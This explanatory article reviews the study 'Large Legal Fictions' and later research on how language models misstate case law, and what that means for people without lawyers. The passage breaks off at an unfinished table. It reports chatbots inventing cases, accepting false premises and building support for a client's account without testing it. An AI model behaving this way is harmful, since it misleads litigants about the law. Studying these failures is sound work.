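# Matthew Dahl on AI legal help and people without lawyers

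## What the paper studied and what it concluded about access to justice

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, measured how often language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, misstate American case law. The models of that time answered most of the questions incorrectly. The four authors used the pattern of errors to assess how chatbots might affect access to justice, which means people's ability to use the law to resolve their problems, whatever they can pay. They concluded that the people who could gain most from cheap legal help also run the highest risk when they get it from a chatbot.

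Matthew Dahl, the lead author, was then studying for a law degree and a doctorate in political science at Yale. He had worked on legal errors in language models as a 2023 summer fellow at Stanford's RegLab, a research group, according to Stanford RegLab's *Matthew Dahl*. His co-authors Varun Magesh, Mirac Suzgun and Daniel E. Ho, the RegLab's director, were all at Stanford. Dahl and colleagues posted a first version, which tested three models, on 2 January 2024. They added a fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4, before the *Journal of Legal Analysis* published the article on 26 June.

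### Why people go without a lawyer

A pro se litigant, called a litigant in person in England, is someone in a court case without a lawyer. The United States Constitution gives anyone accused of a crime the right to a lawyer, but it doesn't extend that right to civil court, where people can lose their homes or the custody of their children. There is far too little free legal help for the poor. The Legal Services Corporation, the country's largest funder of civil legal aid, reported in *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) that the organizations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them. A family of four qualified in 2026 if it earned $41,250 a year or less. The White House has proposed ending the corporation's grants.

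The Legal Services Corporation's *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) reports that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. This figure, the corporation's latest for unmet need, comes from a survey of more than 5,000 adults in late 2021 and covers only problems that people said had affected their lives substantially.

The figure counts problems, most of which never reach a court, so it is not the share of litigants who lack a lawyer. It also includes problems for which nobody sought help. Low-income people sought legal help for only a quarter of their substantial problems. Of those who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% mentioned worry about the cost as a reason.

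The shortage also affects people above the poverty line. In the same survey, people with incomes of at least four times the federal poverty level did not get enough help for 78% of their substantial problems. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026) reports that middle-class Americans, about 52% of adults, almost never qualify for a free lawyer and often face court cases alone. So considerably more people could use cheap legal help than appear in court without a lawyer.

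Chatbots looked like a way around the cost, and Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, made that case early. Five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he spent about an hour prompting it to write most of a scholarly paper on its own uses in law, *The Implications of ChatGPT for Legal Services and Society* (Perlman, 2023). In an epilogue he wrote himself, he argued that AI could help with the public's "enormous unmet civil legal needs" in matters such as child custody, debt collection, eviction and foreclosure. He thought people could use the tools to help themselves, and lawyers could use them to reach many more clients.

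Perlman wrote that ChatGPT's explanation of personal jurisdiction (a court's power over a particular defendant) left out parts of the doctrine and could mislead a reader, and that a casual user would not know what to ask to get a better one. But he expected these limitations to be temporary. Dahl and colleagues cite him among the optimists and present their own results as a reason to temper that optimism.

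### Why an invented case matters

Dahl and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean an answer from a language model that does not match the actual law. The model may invent a case, or name a real case and get its holding (the legal rule that the court laid down) wrong. Researchers also use the word for a summary that misreports its source document, or for text that departs from a model's training data, but Dahl and colleagues left those aside. A lawyer might even welcome a little invention in an argument, they point out, if it produced a new analogy, but a false statement of the law has no such use.

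American courts follow earlier decisions, a principle called stare decisis. A Supreme Court ruling binds every court below it. The courts of appeals, one level down, set the law for the federal courts in their regions. The district courts are the trial courts where most federal cases begin, and their rulings do not bind other courts. A legal argument therefore consists largely of showing that an earlier court, preferably a higher one, has already decided the point. An argument that relies on a nonexistent case has no support on that point. Citing a real case that held something else may damage the argument just as badly, and the mistake is harder to spot because the citation leads to a real decision.

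The danger was already public when the study began. In 2023 a Manhattan lawyer submitted a brief that ChatGPT had largely written, and the judge found it full of "bogus judicial decisions" and bogus quotations. Chief Justice John Roberts soon discussed hallucinations in his annual report on the federal courts, as Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the study authors' plain-language summary, recounts. But nobody had measured how often chatbots invent cases, and one brief could not show whether it happened once in a thousand answers or every other time.

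### How the four authors tested the models

Court decisions suit this kind of measurement well because every published case has a record of which court decided it, who wrote the opinion, where the text is printed, and whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below. Dahl and colleagues gathered these records from several legal databases and turned them into questions with known answers.

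They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of three levels of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. They balanced the sample by year and, below the Supreme Court, by place, so that it included enough older cases and cases from less busy regions. They wrote 14 kinds of question and sorted them by difficulty. The easy ones asked whether a case was real, which court decided it, what its citation was and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation from the opinion, an earlier case it cited, or the year the Supreme Court overruled it. The hardest asked for a case's central legal question, what the court held, or whether two decisions agreed with each other.

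For nine of the 14 kinds of question, the authors had the right answer on record, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that differ from it. The other five, such as the central holding, have answers that a computer could not check against any database. For these, the authors asked the model the same question twice, with its settings adjusted so that the wording and content could vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers cannot both be right, so every contradiction reveals at least one error. This method misses errors when the model gives the same wrong answer twice, so the rates for these five kinds are minimums. They also rest on much smaller samples, 100 cases at each level of court.

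In one of two further tests that went beyond error rates, the authors asked the models questions with false premises. They asked for the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled, or about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented. A model passed if it declined to give the year or describe the dissent. The authors call the tendency to answer anyway "contra-factual bias".

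The other test measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The authors sampled ten more answers to a question and checked how many agreed with the model's standard answer. If nine agreed, they treated the model as 90% confident, and a well-calibrated model would be right about 90% of the time on such questions.

The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all in public use in 2023. Stanford HAI reports more than 200,000 queries for each of the three models in the first version, and adding GPT-4 brings the total to more than 800,000. Each model answered from its training alone, as an ordinary chatbot did at the time, with no legal database to search. The tests did not use retrieval, in which a model first searches a collection of documents and bases its answer on what it finds.

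Across the nine kinds of question with recorded answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with the other two models in between. The paper's first version did not include GPT-4, and some accounts of the paper still cite that version's range of 69% to 88%. Dahl and colleagues called these findings the first systematic evidence of legal hallucinations in publicly available models.

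These percentages are out of date, since they describe four models from 2023, and they were a narrow measure even then. They count a misnamed judge as a hallucination just like an invented citation, though only the invented citation is likely to seriously damage a brief. The sample also gives an obscure nineteenth-century ruling the same weight as a famous modern one, while people with a legal problem mostly need current law. Both choices could make the rates overstate the risk to litigants. But the rates could also understate it, because litigants usually ask what an opinion means for them, which is harder than naming who wrote it. The rates show that these models were unreliable sources of case law, but not how often a chatbot would have misadvised a tenant.

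### The conclusion and the three claims inside it

In their discussion Dahl and colleagues name four circumstances in which the risks of using general-purpose models are especially high. They apply to litigants who are:

- filing in lower courts, or in courts in less prominent parts of the country
- looking for more complex legal information
- asking questions that rest on a mistaken premise
- unsure how far to trust the model's answers

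They conclude that the risks of using large language models (LLMs) are "highest for those who would benefit from LLMs most", whom they identify as "under-resourced or *pro se* litigants". The risk could be higher because these people receive more wrong answers, or because each wrong answer harms them more. The authors lean toward the first explanation in their summary for Stanford HAI, where they write that the people who would benefit most are "precisely those who the LLMs are least well-equipped to serve", which is a claim about how well the models perform.

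Readers tend to take the conclusion as a single finding. It contains three claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

Dahl and colleagues claim that models err more on the things that people without lawyers need. They found that wrong answers were more common for lower courts and, broadly, for harder questions, and that most of the models often went along with a false premise. But the study tested only models and contains no record of what pro se litigants ask chatbots, so the researchers had to infer that these litigants are the ones who face the four circumstances. That inference is reasonable in places, since hardly anyone's case begins in the Supreme Court and a person with no legal training is more likely to start from a wrong idea of what the law is.

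The experiments did not test whether people without lawyers also catch fewer of the errors than lawyers do, because no people took part. The closest result is that all four models were overconfident, so a user could not safely rely on a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept. That overconfidence would mislead a lawyer too, but on this view lawyers are protected because they have other ways to check.

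In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2023), a Suffolk University interview, Perlman described asking a chatbot a question about legal ethics, his own field. It gave an answer he knew to be wrong and, when he asked why, quoted a nonexistent version of a rule. He began to doubt himself, and wondered how such an answer would affect people who did not know the subject. He did catch the error, however, and his account covers only one expert and one question, so its extension to other people is conjecture.

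The broadest claim is that AI may therefore widen inequality in access to legal services. Dahl and colleagues put it cautiously, saying that they "echo concerns" other scholars had raised and that the spread of language models "may ultimately exacerbate" existing inequalities. They tested models against court records and did not measure how AI affects people. The claim also does not follow from higher risk alone, because a tenant who gets a partly wrong answer might still do better than one who gets no answer. Inequality could grow even then, if lawyers and their paying clients gained more from the same tools. To find out, researchers would have to compare how people with and without lawyers fare when they use AI and when they do not.

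## Why the risk is said to be highest for people without lawyers

Language models are said to err most on what people without lawyers need. This claim rests on four circumstances that Dahl and colleagues named: lower or less prominent courts, complex questions, mistaken premises, and uncertainty about how far to trust an answer. Related tests that other researchers have since run on newer models support some of these better than others.

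### Lower and less prominent courts

When Dahl and colleagues pooled their questions, they found the lowest error rates for Supreme Court cases, higher ones for the courts of appeals and the highest for the district courts. They call this discouraging, because most litigants never reach the Supreme Court and may need to know the law of the court where they start. GPT-4's error rates on four of the questions show a less regular pattern:

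| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What did the court hold? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The prompts for the first three questions included a few example answers. The last row comes from only 100 cases at each level.

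The steep rise in the first row is partly due to how the question was asked. The prompt included the case's citation, which names the series of books that printed the opinion, and each level of court has its own series. Only the Supreme Court appears in the *U.S. Reports*, so GPT-4 could easily identify it from the citation. For the lower courts, it had to choose among 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts, and it did far better than chance on both. The question about the opinion's author has a similar bias, since only a little over a hundred people have ever sat on the Supreme Court.

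The pattern reversed for citations, but only for GPT-4 and only when the prompt contained examples. Without examples, GPT-4 got 62%, 73% and 61% wrong, and the other three models always did worse on lower-court citations. The question about holdings is better evidence than either, because nobody can guess a holding from a citation and a litigant might need one. The samples are large enough to distinguish the Supreme Court from the two lower levels, but not those two from each other.

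Geography mattered less, with rates for all the courts of appeals between roughly 68% and 76%. The models did best on the regions that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine, and tended to do worse in the middle of the country. They did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential of these courts. The age of a case was more of a problem, because litigants usually need current law and the models did worst on the oldest and newest Supreme Court decisions. They did best on those from 1953 to 1969.

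An objection to this argument is that the error rates for district court cases overstate the problem, though the rates for the courts of appeals do not. A person who files in a district court mainly needs Supreme Court and appeals court decisions, statutes and procedural rules, rather than that court's past rulings, which do not bind other courts.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the study tested the models only on federal case law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that state courts hear the vast majority of American civil cases, and that about three-quarters of the twenty million cases they receive each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. In federal civil cases, the share was 27% between 2000 and 2019. The study therefore left out the courts where most people without lawyers appear. The models plausibly knew state law even less well, but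 the data cannot confirm this.

Later tests of local law also found that models' performance varies by place. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested models on questions about unemployment law in each state. When they answered from training alone, scores ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi, where 1 is perfect. With retrieval, they ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. These results don't show that prominence explains the differences, since the laws of Mississippi and Arkansas are not obviously the best known in the country.

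In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with web search on practical details of government services in the United States, Canada and Australia, such as eligibility rules, deadlines and fees. Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy was 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones, while the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models barely changed, perhaps because they searched much more often for local questions. Five people with an ordinary search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of the questions, better than any of the models.

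Test results from outside the United States also differ. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) reports that three models, none of them a leading one, cited the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's data protection law, but only 6.5% to 40% of the time for the Saudi equivalent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best models answered more than 85% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but choosing from four options is much easier than producing an article number.

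### Complex questions

For most of their hardest questions, Dahl and colleagues counted how often a model contradicted itself, for example by saying in one answer that a court allowed some evidence and in another that the court excluded it. This count gives a minimum for the share of questions that drew at least one wrong answer. A litigant who asks only once faces the error rate for single answers, which can be lower. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding in 60 of 100 Supreme Court cases. If one answer in each of those pairs was right and the model made no other errors, 60 of its 200 answers were wrong, or 30%.

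In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) manually checked 300 of the holdings that models had generated for Dahl and colleagues' study against a commercial legal database. They could confirm only 42 as accurate. If those 300 were typical, about 86% of single answers to this question were wrong, so the contradiction counts probably did not exaggerate the problem.

Error rates follow task difficulty less closely than this suggests. Dahl and his co-authors classed naming an opinion's author as an easy task, yet GPT-4 failed at it more often than the minimum rate for central holdings. GPT-4 was also wrong about 45% of the time when asked whether the Supreme Court had affirmed or reversed, and when asked whether two of the Court's decisions agreed. Each question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time.

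These questions may also not come up often. Few litigants type in the name of a case and ask what it held. Most describe a problem and ask what to do, and many of the cases people handle alone are routine, such as evictions and small claims. The rule a tenant needs may appear on hundreds of web pages, so a model could state it correctly even if it could not reliably describe the cases behind it. A wrong holding would then harm the tenant later, when they had to cite authority to a judge.

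But a routine type of case can still raise a hard question. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, equipped with tools for searching the web and case law, on 413 research questions written by practising lawyers. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every element the lawyers considered necessary and its sources passed a check. On average, models answered 44% of the health law questions correctly, but only 15% of the family law questions. They were correct on 20% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities and 30% of the rest, and every model did worse on the questions that required reconciling authorities.

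The family law result matters here because a parent in a custody dispute has no general right to a lawyer. But it rests on only 45 questions, which lawyers wrote to test legal research, so they are probably harder than what most parents would ask. Even so, complexity clearly causes errors in current models.

### Questions with a mistaken premise

In Dahl and colleagues' false-premise tests, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time when asked when a case was overruled, though the case never had been. It described a nonexistent dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2 almost never did, but it often rejected the premise by stating that a real case or judge did not exist. In the separate test of whether cases were real, it labeled every case nonexistent when the prompt included examples. Its good score on false premises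 is therefore weak evidence that it could spot a mistake.

Suppose a state lets tenants withhold rent over a broken heater only after they give the landlord written notice. A tenant has heard that she can just stop paying, and she asks a chatbot which case lets her do so. If the chatbot doesn't correct her mistake, it will offer her a case, perhaps an invented one or a real one about something else. She stops paying without giving notice, and the landlord now has grounds to evict her. A good answer would begin with the notice requirement, which she didn't ask about because she didn't know it existed.

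Dahl and colleagues describe this as a conflict between being faithful to the user's prompt, including its assumptions, and being faithful to the facts. A model cannot do both when the prompt assumes something false. They suggest that putting the facts first might be best for people who represent themselves, but that the reverse could be true for sophisticated lawyers, who may be less vulnerable to this kind of error. A lawyer may want a model to assume, for the sake of argument, that a precedent no longer applies, and would find repeated corrections a nuisance.

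Dahl and his co-authors leave that choice to developers and ask them to be open about it. The choice is hard because the same chatbot serves both groups, and a question often doesn't show who is asking. A model can also mislead people by going too far and rejecting true premises, as Llama 2 did.

The test premises were artificial, since hardly any tenant has a mistaken belief about who dissented in an appeal. The results show that models tend to go along with the question, and it is an inference that they would do the same with popular misconceptions about law. *DLawBench* (2026) strengthens that inference because its setup is much closer to the tenant's situation. It simulates consultations between a client and a model acting as the lawyer, and it found that models adopted the client's account of the dispute and built legal support for it without testing it first.

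Better models accept false premises less often. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted 18% to 25% of 51 false premises about Islamic law, while GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, accepted 86%. But a model can go wrong even when it checks a user's premise against an official source, because the source may be incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that a government compilation of state unemployment law, which the researchers had used as their answer key, omitted many valid provisions.

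Results were less reassuring in a test on American case law. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) showed models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several listed holdings the court was citing. He had removed the right holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 items, so the correct answer to those was "none of these". The six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. All six were relatively cheap and ran with little or no reasoning, so leading models may do better.

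### How far to trust an answer

A model's mistakes are less dangerous if its confidence shows where they are likely to be. Researchers measure this with expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Say a model gives 100 answers. It is 90% confident in 60 of them, and 45 of those (75%) are right, a gap of 15 points. It is 50% confident in the other 40, and 18 of those (45%) are right, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

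Dahl and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.190 for GPT-4, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.057 for PaLM 2 and 0.421 for Llama 2. PaLM 2 was better calibrated than GPT-4 although it got more answers wrong, which is possible because calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 20% of the time and always 20% confident has a calibration error of zero but is still a poor source of law.

But users never saw these confidence levels. The authors inferred them from repeated sampling, whereas a chatbot normally gives one fluent reply. A litigant could similarly repeat the question in a new conversation, but if the model is overconfident, getting the same answer again proves little. Counting being unsure as a risk in itself is also odd, because a person who doubts an answer has a reason to check it and is in less danger than someone who feels sure and is wrong.

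For most users, it matters more whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this with factual questions in six fields, including law, but its overall results are not specific to law. The company's "hallucination rate" also differs from Dahl and colleagues' measure. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 50% would have given 20 wrong answers.

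On this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% around the start of November 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). How far a litigant can trust a confident answer now depends heavily on which chatbot they use, and they are unlikely to know these figures.

Good calibration on legal questions is technically possible. Demir also tested "decision models", a new type that gives a probability for each listed option instead of a written answer. One of them, Jev, had a calibration error of 0.056. It also erred toward caution, choosing no holding in 26% of the items where the right one was present. But these models can only rate options that are already written, so they could check a chatbot's answer but not replace the chatbot.

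### What newer models still get wrong

Invented cases have become much less common since 2023, though the decline has not been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then checked the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, meaning the case did not exist or the name and citation did not match. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for claims they do not support, so the full error rates were probably higher.

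Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in Drozdov and colleagues' test, gave a fully correct answer to 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. By 5 November, Vals AI's updated ranking, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 55.8%. Requiring a fully correct answer is a strict standard, and Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the available partial credit. But across the 13 models in the original test, answers lacked at least one of the most heavily weighted elements, such as the main legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions.

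Search weakens the concern about lower courts more than the other three. The models of 2023 had to recall local law from training, while a current chatbot can look it up, though it doesn't always do so. In the CIVI test, Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 13.5% of questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on almost all of them, and the researchers traced 72% of all failures to retrieval. Search helps less with complex questions and mistaken premises. It can turn up two conflicting authorities without settling which one governs, and a chatbot that looks for support for a false belief may well find some.

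The newer scores may also overstate how well the models would serve litigants without lawyers. Lou and Shin point out that legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already organized, with the relevant facts selected and the procedural situation clear. People without lawyers often leave out facts that matter or bury them in a long story. When Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions, the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. They present this as a starting point for research, and the models were already old, so it remains unclear how much a layperson's wording would reduce a leading model's accuracy today.

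## Who can check an AI's legal answer

Dahl and colleagues wrote that experienced legal practitioners "may find some value" in language models for certain tasks, provided they verify both their own prompts and the models' answers. They also warned scholars who use models as research assistants, and teachers who use them as aids for students, against letting the models' biases into their own work. For example, the models tended to credit too many opinions to the same few judges. They concluded that AI must "augment" lawyers, researchers and litigants.

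The paper has less practical advice for litigants. Dahl and his coauthors thought user education might reduce the risks from mistaken premises and misplaced trust, but they considered local law and complex questions harder problems. A litigant has to check an answer to rely on it safely, and many people without lawyers lack the skills and sources to do that.

### What checking takes

A lawyer first checks the question, because a false premise in it can make the answer wrong. The lawyer then has to find each cited case, read it, and confirm that it supports the point and is still good law. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes how to catch each kind of mistake. She wrote the guide for Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court records.

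Anyone can look up a case that an AI cites. CourtListener has a free page where a person can paste in a citation and get the matching case, if there is one. The page looks up one citation at a time, and the version that checks a whole brief is for software developers. But a failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that many opinions are available only in Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial databases, and some aren't even there.

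Reading the opinion costs nothing if the text is free online, but a person without training can easily misread it. Suppose the tenant with the broken heater finds the case her chatbot cited and sees the sentence "a tenant may withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs." That could be the court's ruling. It could also be the court's summary of what the tenant in that case argued, or part of a dissent, neither of which would help her. Lawyers learn to tell these apart in law school.

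Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each decision. The established citators require paid subscriptions. Free Law Project is building a free one, but it was not ready in November 2026. Until it is, a litigant can search for later opinions that mention the case, which is slow and easy to get wrong, or visit a public law library that subscribes to a commercial database.

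Some mistakes pass all these checks. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every case in such a brief can be real and correctly described. Hicks writes that catching these mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. But a litigant knows the facts of the dispute at first hand, and may notice a wrong date or a distorted event that a lawyer would miss.

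### How much checking changes the risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives wrong answers 20% of the time, both to lawyers and to litigants without lawyers. A lawyer who catches 90% of the errors would rely on a wrong answer 2% of the time (0.20 × 0.10). A litigant who catches 30% would do so 14% of the time (0.20 × 0.70), or seven times as often.

If a better model erred only 5% of the time, the figures would fall to 0.5% for the lawyer and 3.5% for the litigant. The gap between them would shrink from 12 percentage points to 3, but the litigant's risk would still be seven times the lawyer's. That ratio depends only on the share of errors each person misses, which is 70% for the litigant and 10% for the lawyer.

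Those shares may change as models improve. Better models invent fewer cases, but invented cases are the easiest errors for a litigant to catch. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). People have to read the opinion to catch these. If the remaining errors are harder to spot, lawyers and litigants will both miss a larger share of them, and some of the benefit of the better model will be lost.

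### Whether litigants catch fewer errors

The 90% and 30% in the example are guesses. The closest evidence on the real figures is about how much people trust AI advice and which errors courts have noticed.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 288 members of the public. When participants did not know who had written a piece of legal advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. Yet they could tell the two apart better than chance. The results suggest that laypeople find chatbot advice persuasive, but the experiments did not test whether they would notice a false statement of law.

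The evidence from courts comes mostly from one database. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that an AI made up or misstated. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted 160 American cases in it involving pro se litigants (people without lawyers) and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals. On 12 October 2026, the legal data company Vaquill counted 885 pro se entries and 587 lawyer entries. The total had grown more than fivefold, but the pro se share was still about 60%.

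The pattern in the United Kingdom is similar. The barrister Matthew Lee collects confirmed and suspected cases there. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributed 64 of the 100 entries to litigants in person and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that the figures do not establish how often each group makes mistakes.

Calculating an error rate would require dividing each count by the number of people in that group who used AI in a filing, and nobody knows those numbers. If equal numbers of pro se litigants and lawyers used AI, Vaquill's counts would mean that pro se litigants got caught about 1.5 times as often as lawyers. If three times as many pro se litigants as lawyers used it, the same counts would mean that they got caught about half as often.

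Comparing the counts with everyone who goes to court doesn't settle the matter either, because the database covers both federal and state courts. The pro se share of its American entries is well above the share of federal civil cases that involve someone without a lawyer, but below the share in state courts.

Researchers ran a program that detects AI-written text on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, and it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, The Decoder reports. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, they would account for more of the database even if they checked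 AI's answers equally well.

The database also contains only errors that a court noticed and discussed, and Charlotin states that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. A pro se litigant who faces a bank or a large employer has an opposing lawyer looking for mistakes, but an unrepresented tenant may not check the other side's citations, so some lawyers' errors probably go unnoticed. But a judge may also ignore a pro se litigant's false citation without mentioning it in a decision. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

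It is therefore plausible that litigants catch fewer errors, because they have less training and fewer sources, but the counts don't prove it. The counts are better evidence of a trend over time. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. He had logged 462 in the first quarter of that year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall. Since AI use is apparently still rising, the fall suggests fewer detectable errors per filing.

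### Lawyers miss errors too

Legal training doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will check an AI's answer. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then cited more, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

Time and money seem to matter as well. Pfefferkorn looked up the 129 law firms and government offices behind the lawyers' cases and found that about half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so these shares don't show how often their lawyers make errors. But she points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. The clients of an overworked solo lawyer may not be much better protected than people with no lawyer.

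Large firms make the same mistakes. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez 2026) opens with a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, one of the world's leading firms, who was preparing an expert's declaration in April 2025. She had found the right source, and she gave a chatbot its correct title, year and link and asked only for a formatted citation. The chatbot returned the wrong title and authors, and she filed the citation with the court. She had verified the source before the chatbot introduced these errors, so that check could not catch them.

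Dahl and Martínez then tested how well six leading models format citations under the *Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, which runs to more than 500 pages. On average, the models got 42.6% of citations completely right, ranging from 22.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3% for Claude Opus 5. Because the researchers supplied all the correct information about each source, these figures measure formatting, not knowledge of law. A single comma in the wrong typeface made an answer wrong, so a citation could fail the test and still lead a judge to the right case.

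Paying for a specialized tool has not reliably prevented hallucinations. Magesh, Dahl and others tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research products that had been advertised as avoiding them. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The 2025 study tested earlier versions of the products, so those rates are dated. But in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and it warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies, according to Vaquill.

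The lawyer who catches 90% of errors in the invented example is therefore one who checks the AI's answer. Lawyers who could check it but don't might catch no more errors than a litigant without a lawyer. Such litigants may check everything they can and still miss that a case was overturned, because they have no citator.

### How courts treat unverified filings

In federal civil cases, both lawyers and unrepresented parties must check the legal arguments they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a filing certifies that its legal arguments have support, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." That wording lets a judge expect less of a person without legal training.

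Judges often give only a warning. Of the 17 American pro se entries in Charlotin's database dated 5 to 14 November 2025, eight list a warning and six list no penalty. One court ordered the litigant to justify the filing, and another struck a filing and imposed a $100 penalty. A third dismissed the complaint but did not sanction the plaintiff for the false citations, partly because the plaintiff had apologized.

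Some litigants have paid far more. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that American courts had imposed monetary sanctions on at least 24 pro se litigants since mid-2023, the largest for more than $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg that hallucinations are often only one factor in such sanctions and that many of these litigants are "vexatious", meaning they abuse the courts with repeated or baseless claims. An honest mistake is therefore unlikely to cost that much. Lawyers can also face professional discipline, which Vaquill found in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries.

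British courts face the same problem. In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*, a tribunal had struck out a man's employment claim, and he used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument for his appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, according to Employment Cases Update (2026). A skeleton argument is supposed to be a short outline of a party's case. A litigant could hardly check 300 pages, and the other side and the judge would have to spend hours on them.

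These burdens are the main argument for holding everyone to the same duty. A false citation from a litigant without a lawyer wastes as much of an opponent's time as one from a lawyer, and the opponent may not have a lawyer either. But an equal duty is fair only if people know about it and can carry it out. Liu and colleagues found that courts' guides for pro se litigants, such as New Jersey's guide of December 2024, do not mention AI, hallucinations or the possible penalties.

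It is reasonable to expect a litigant to check that a case exists, at least where a free database covers the court. Canada has come closest to making that check possible for everyone, since its free database, CanLII, contains most court opinions from every province and territory. It is much less reasonable to punish someone for missing a later ruling that only a paid citator would have revealed.

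### Whether automatic checkers could narrow the gap

Liu and colleagues, who work at Princeton, tested whether AI could do the checking. They assembled about 1,300 passages, mostly from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI use was common, and planted errors in them. They then asked five models to find the errors. GPT-5, with tools to search legal databases and the web, caught 82.8%, almost 20 percentage points more than it caught without the tools. Its results varied widely by type of error:

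| Error | What a person needs to catch it | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
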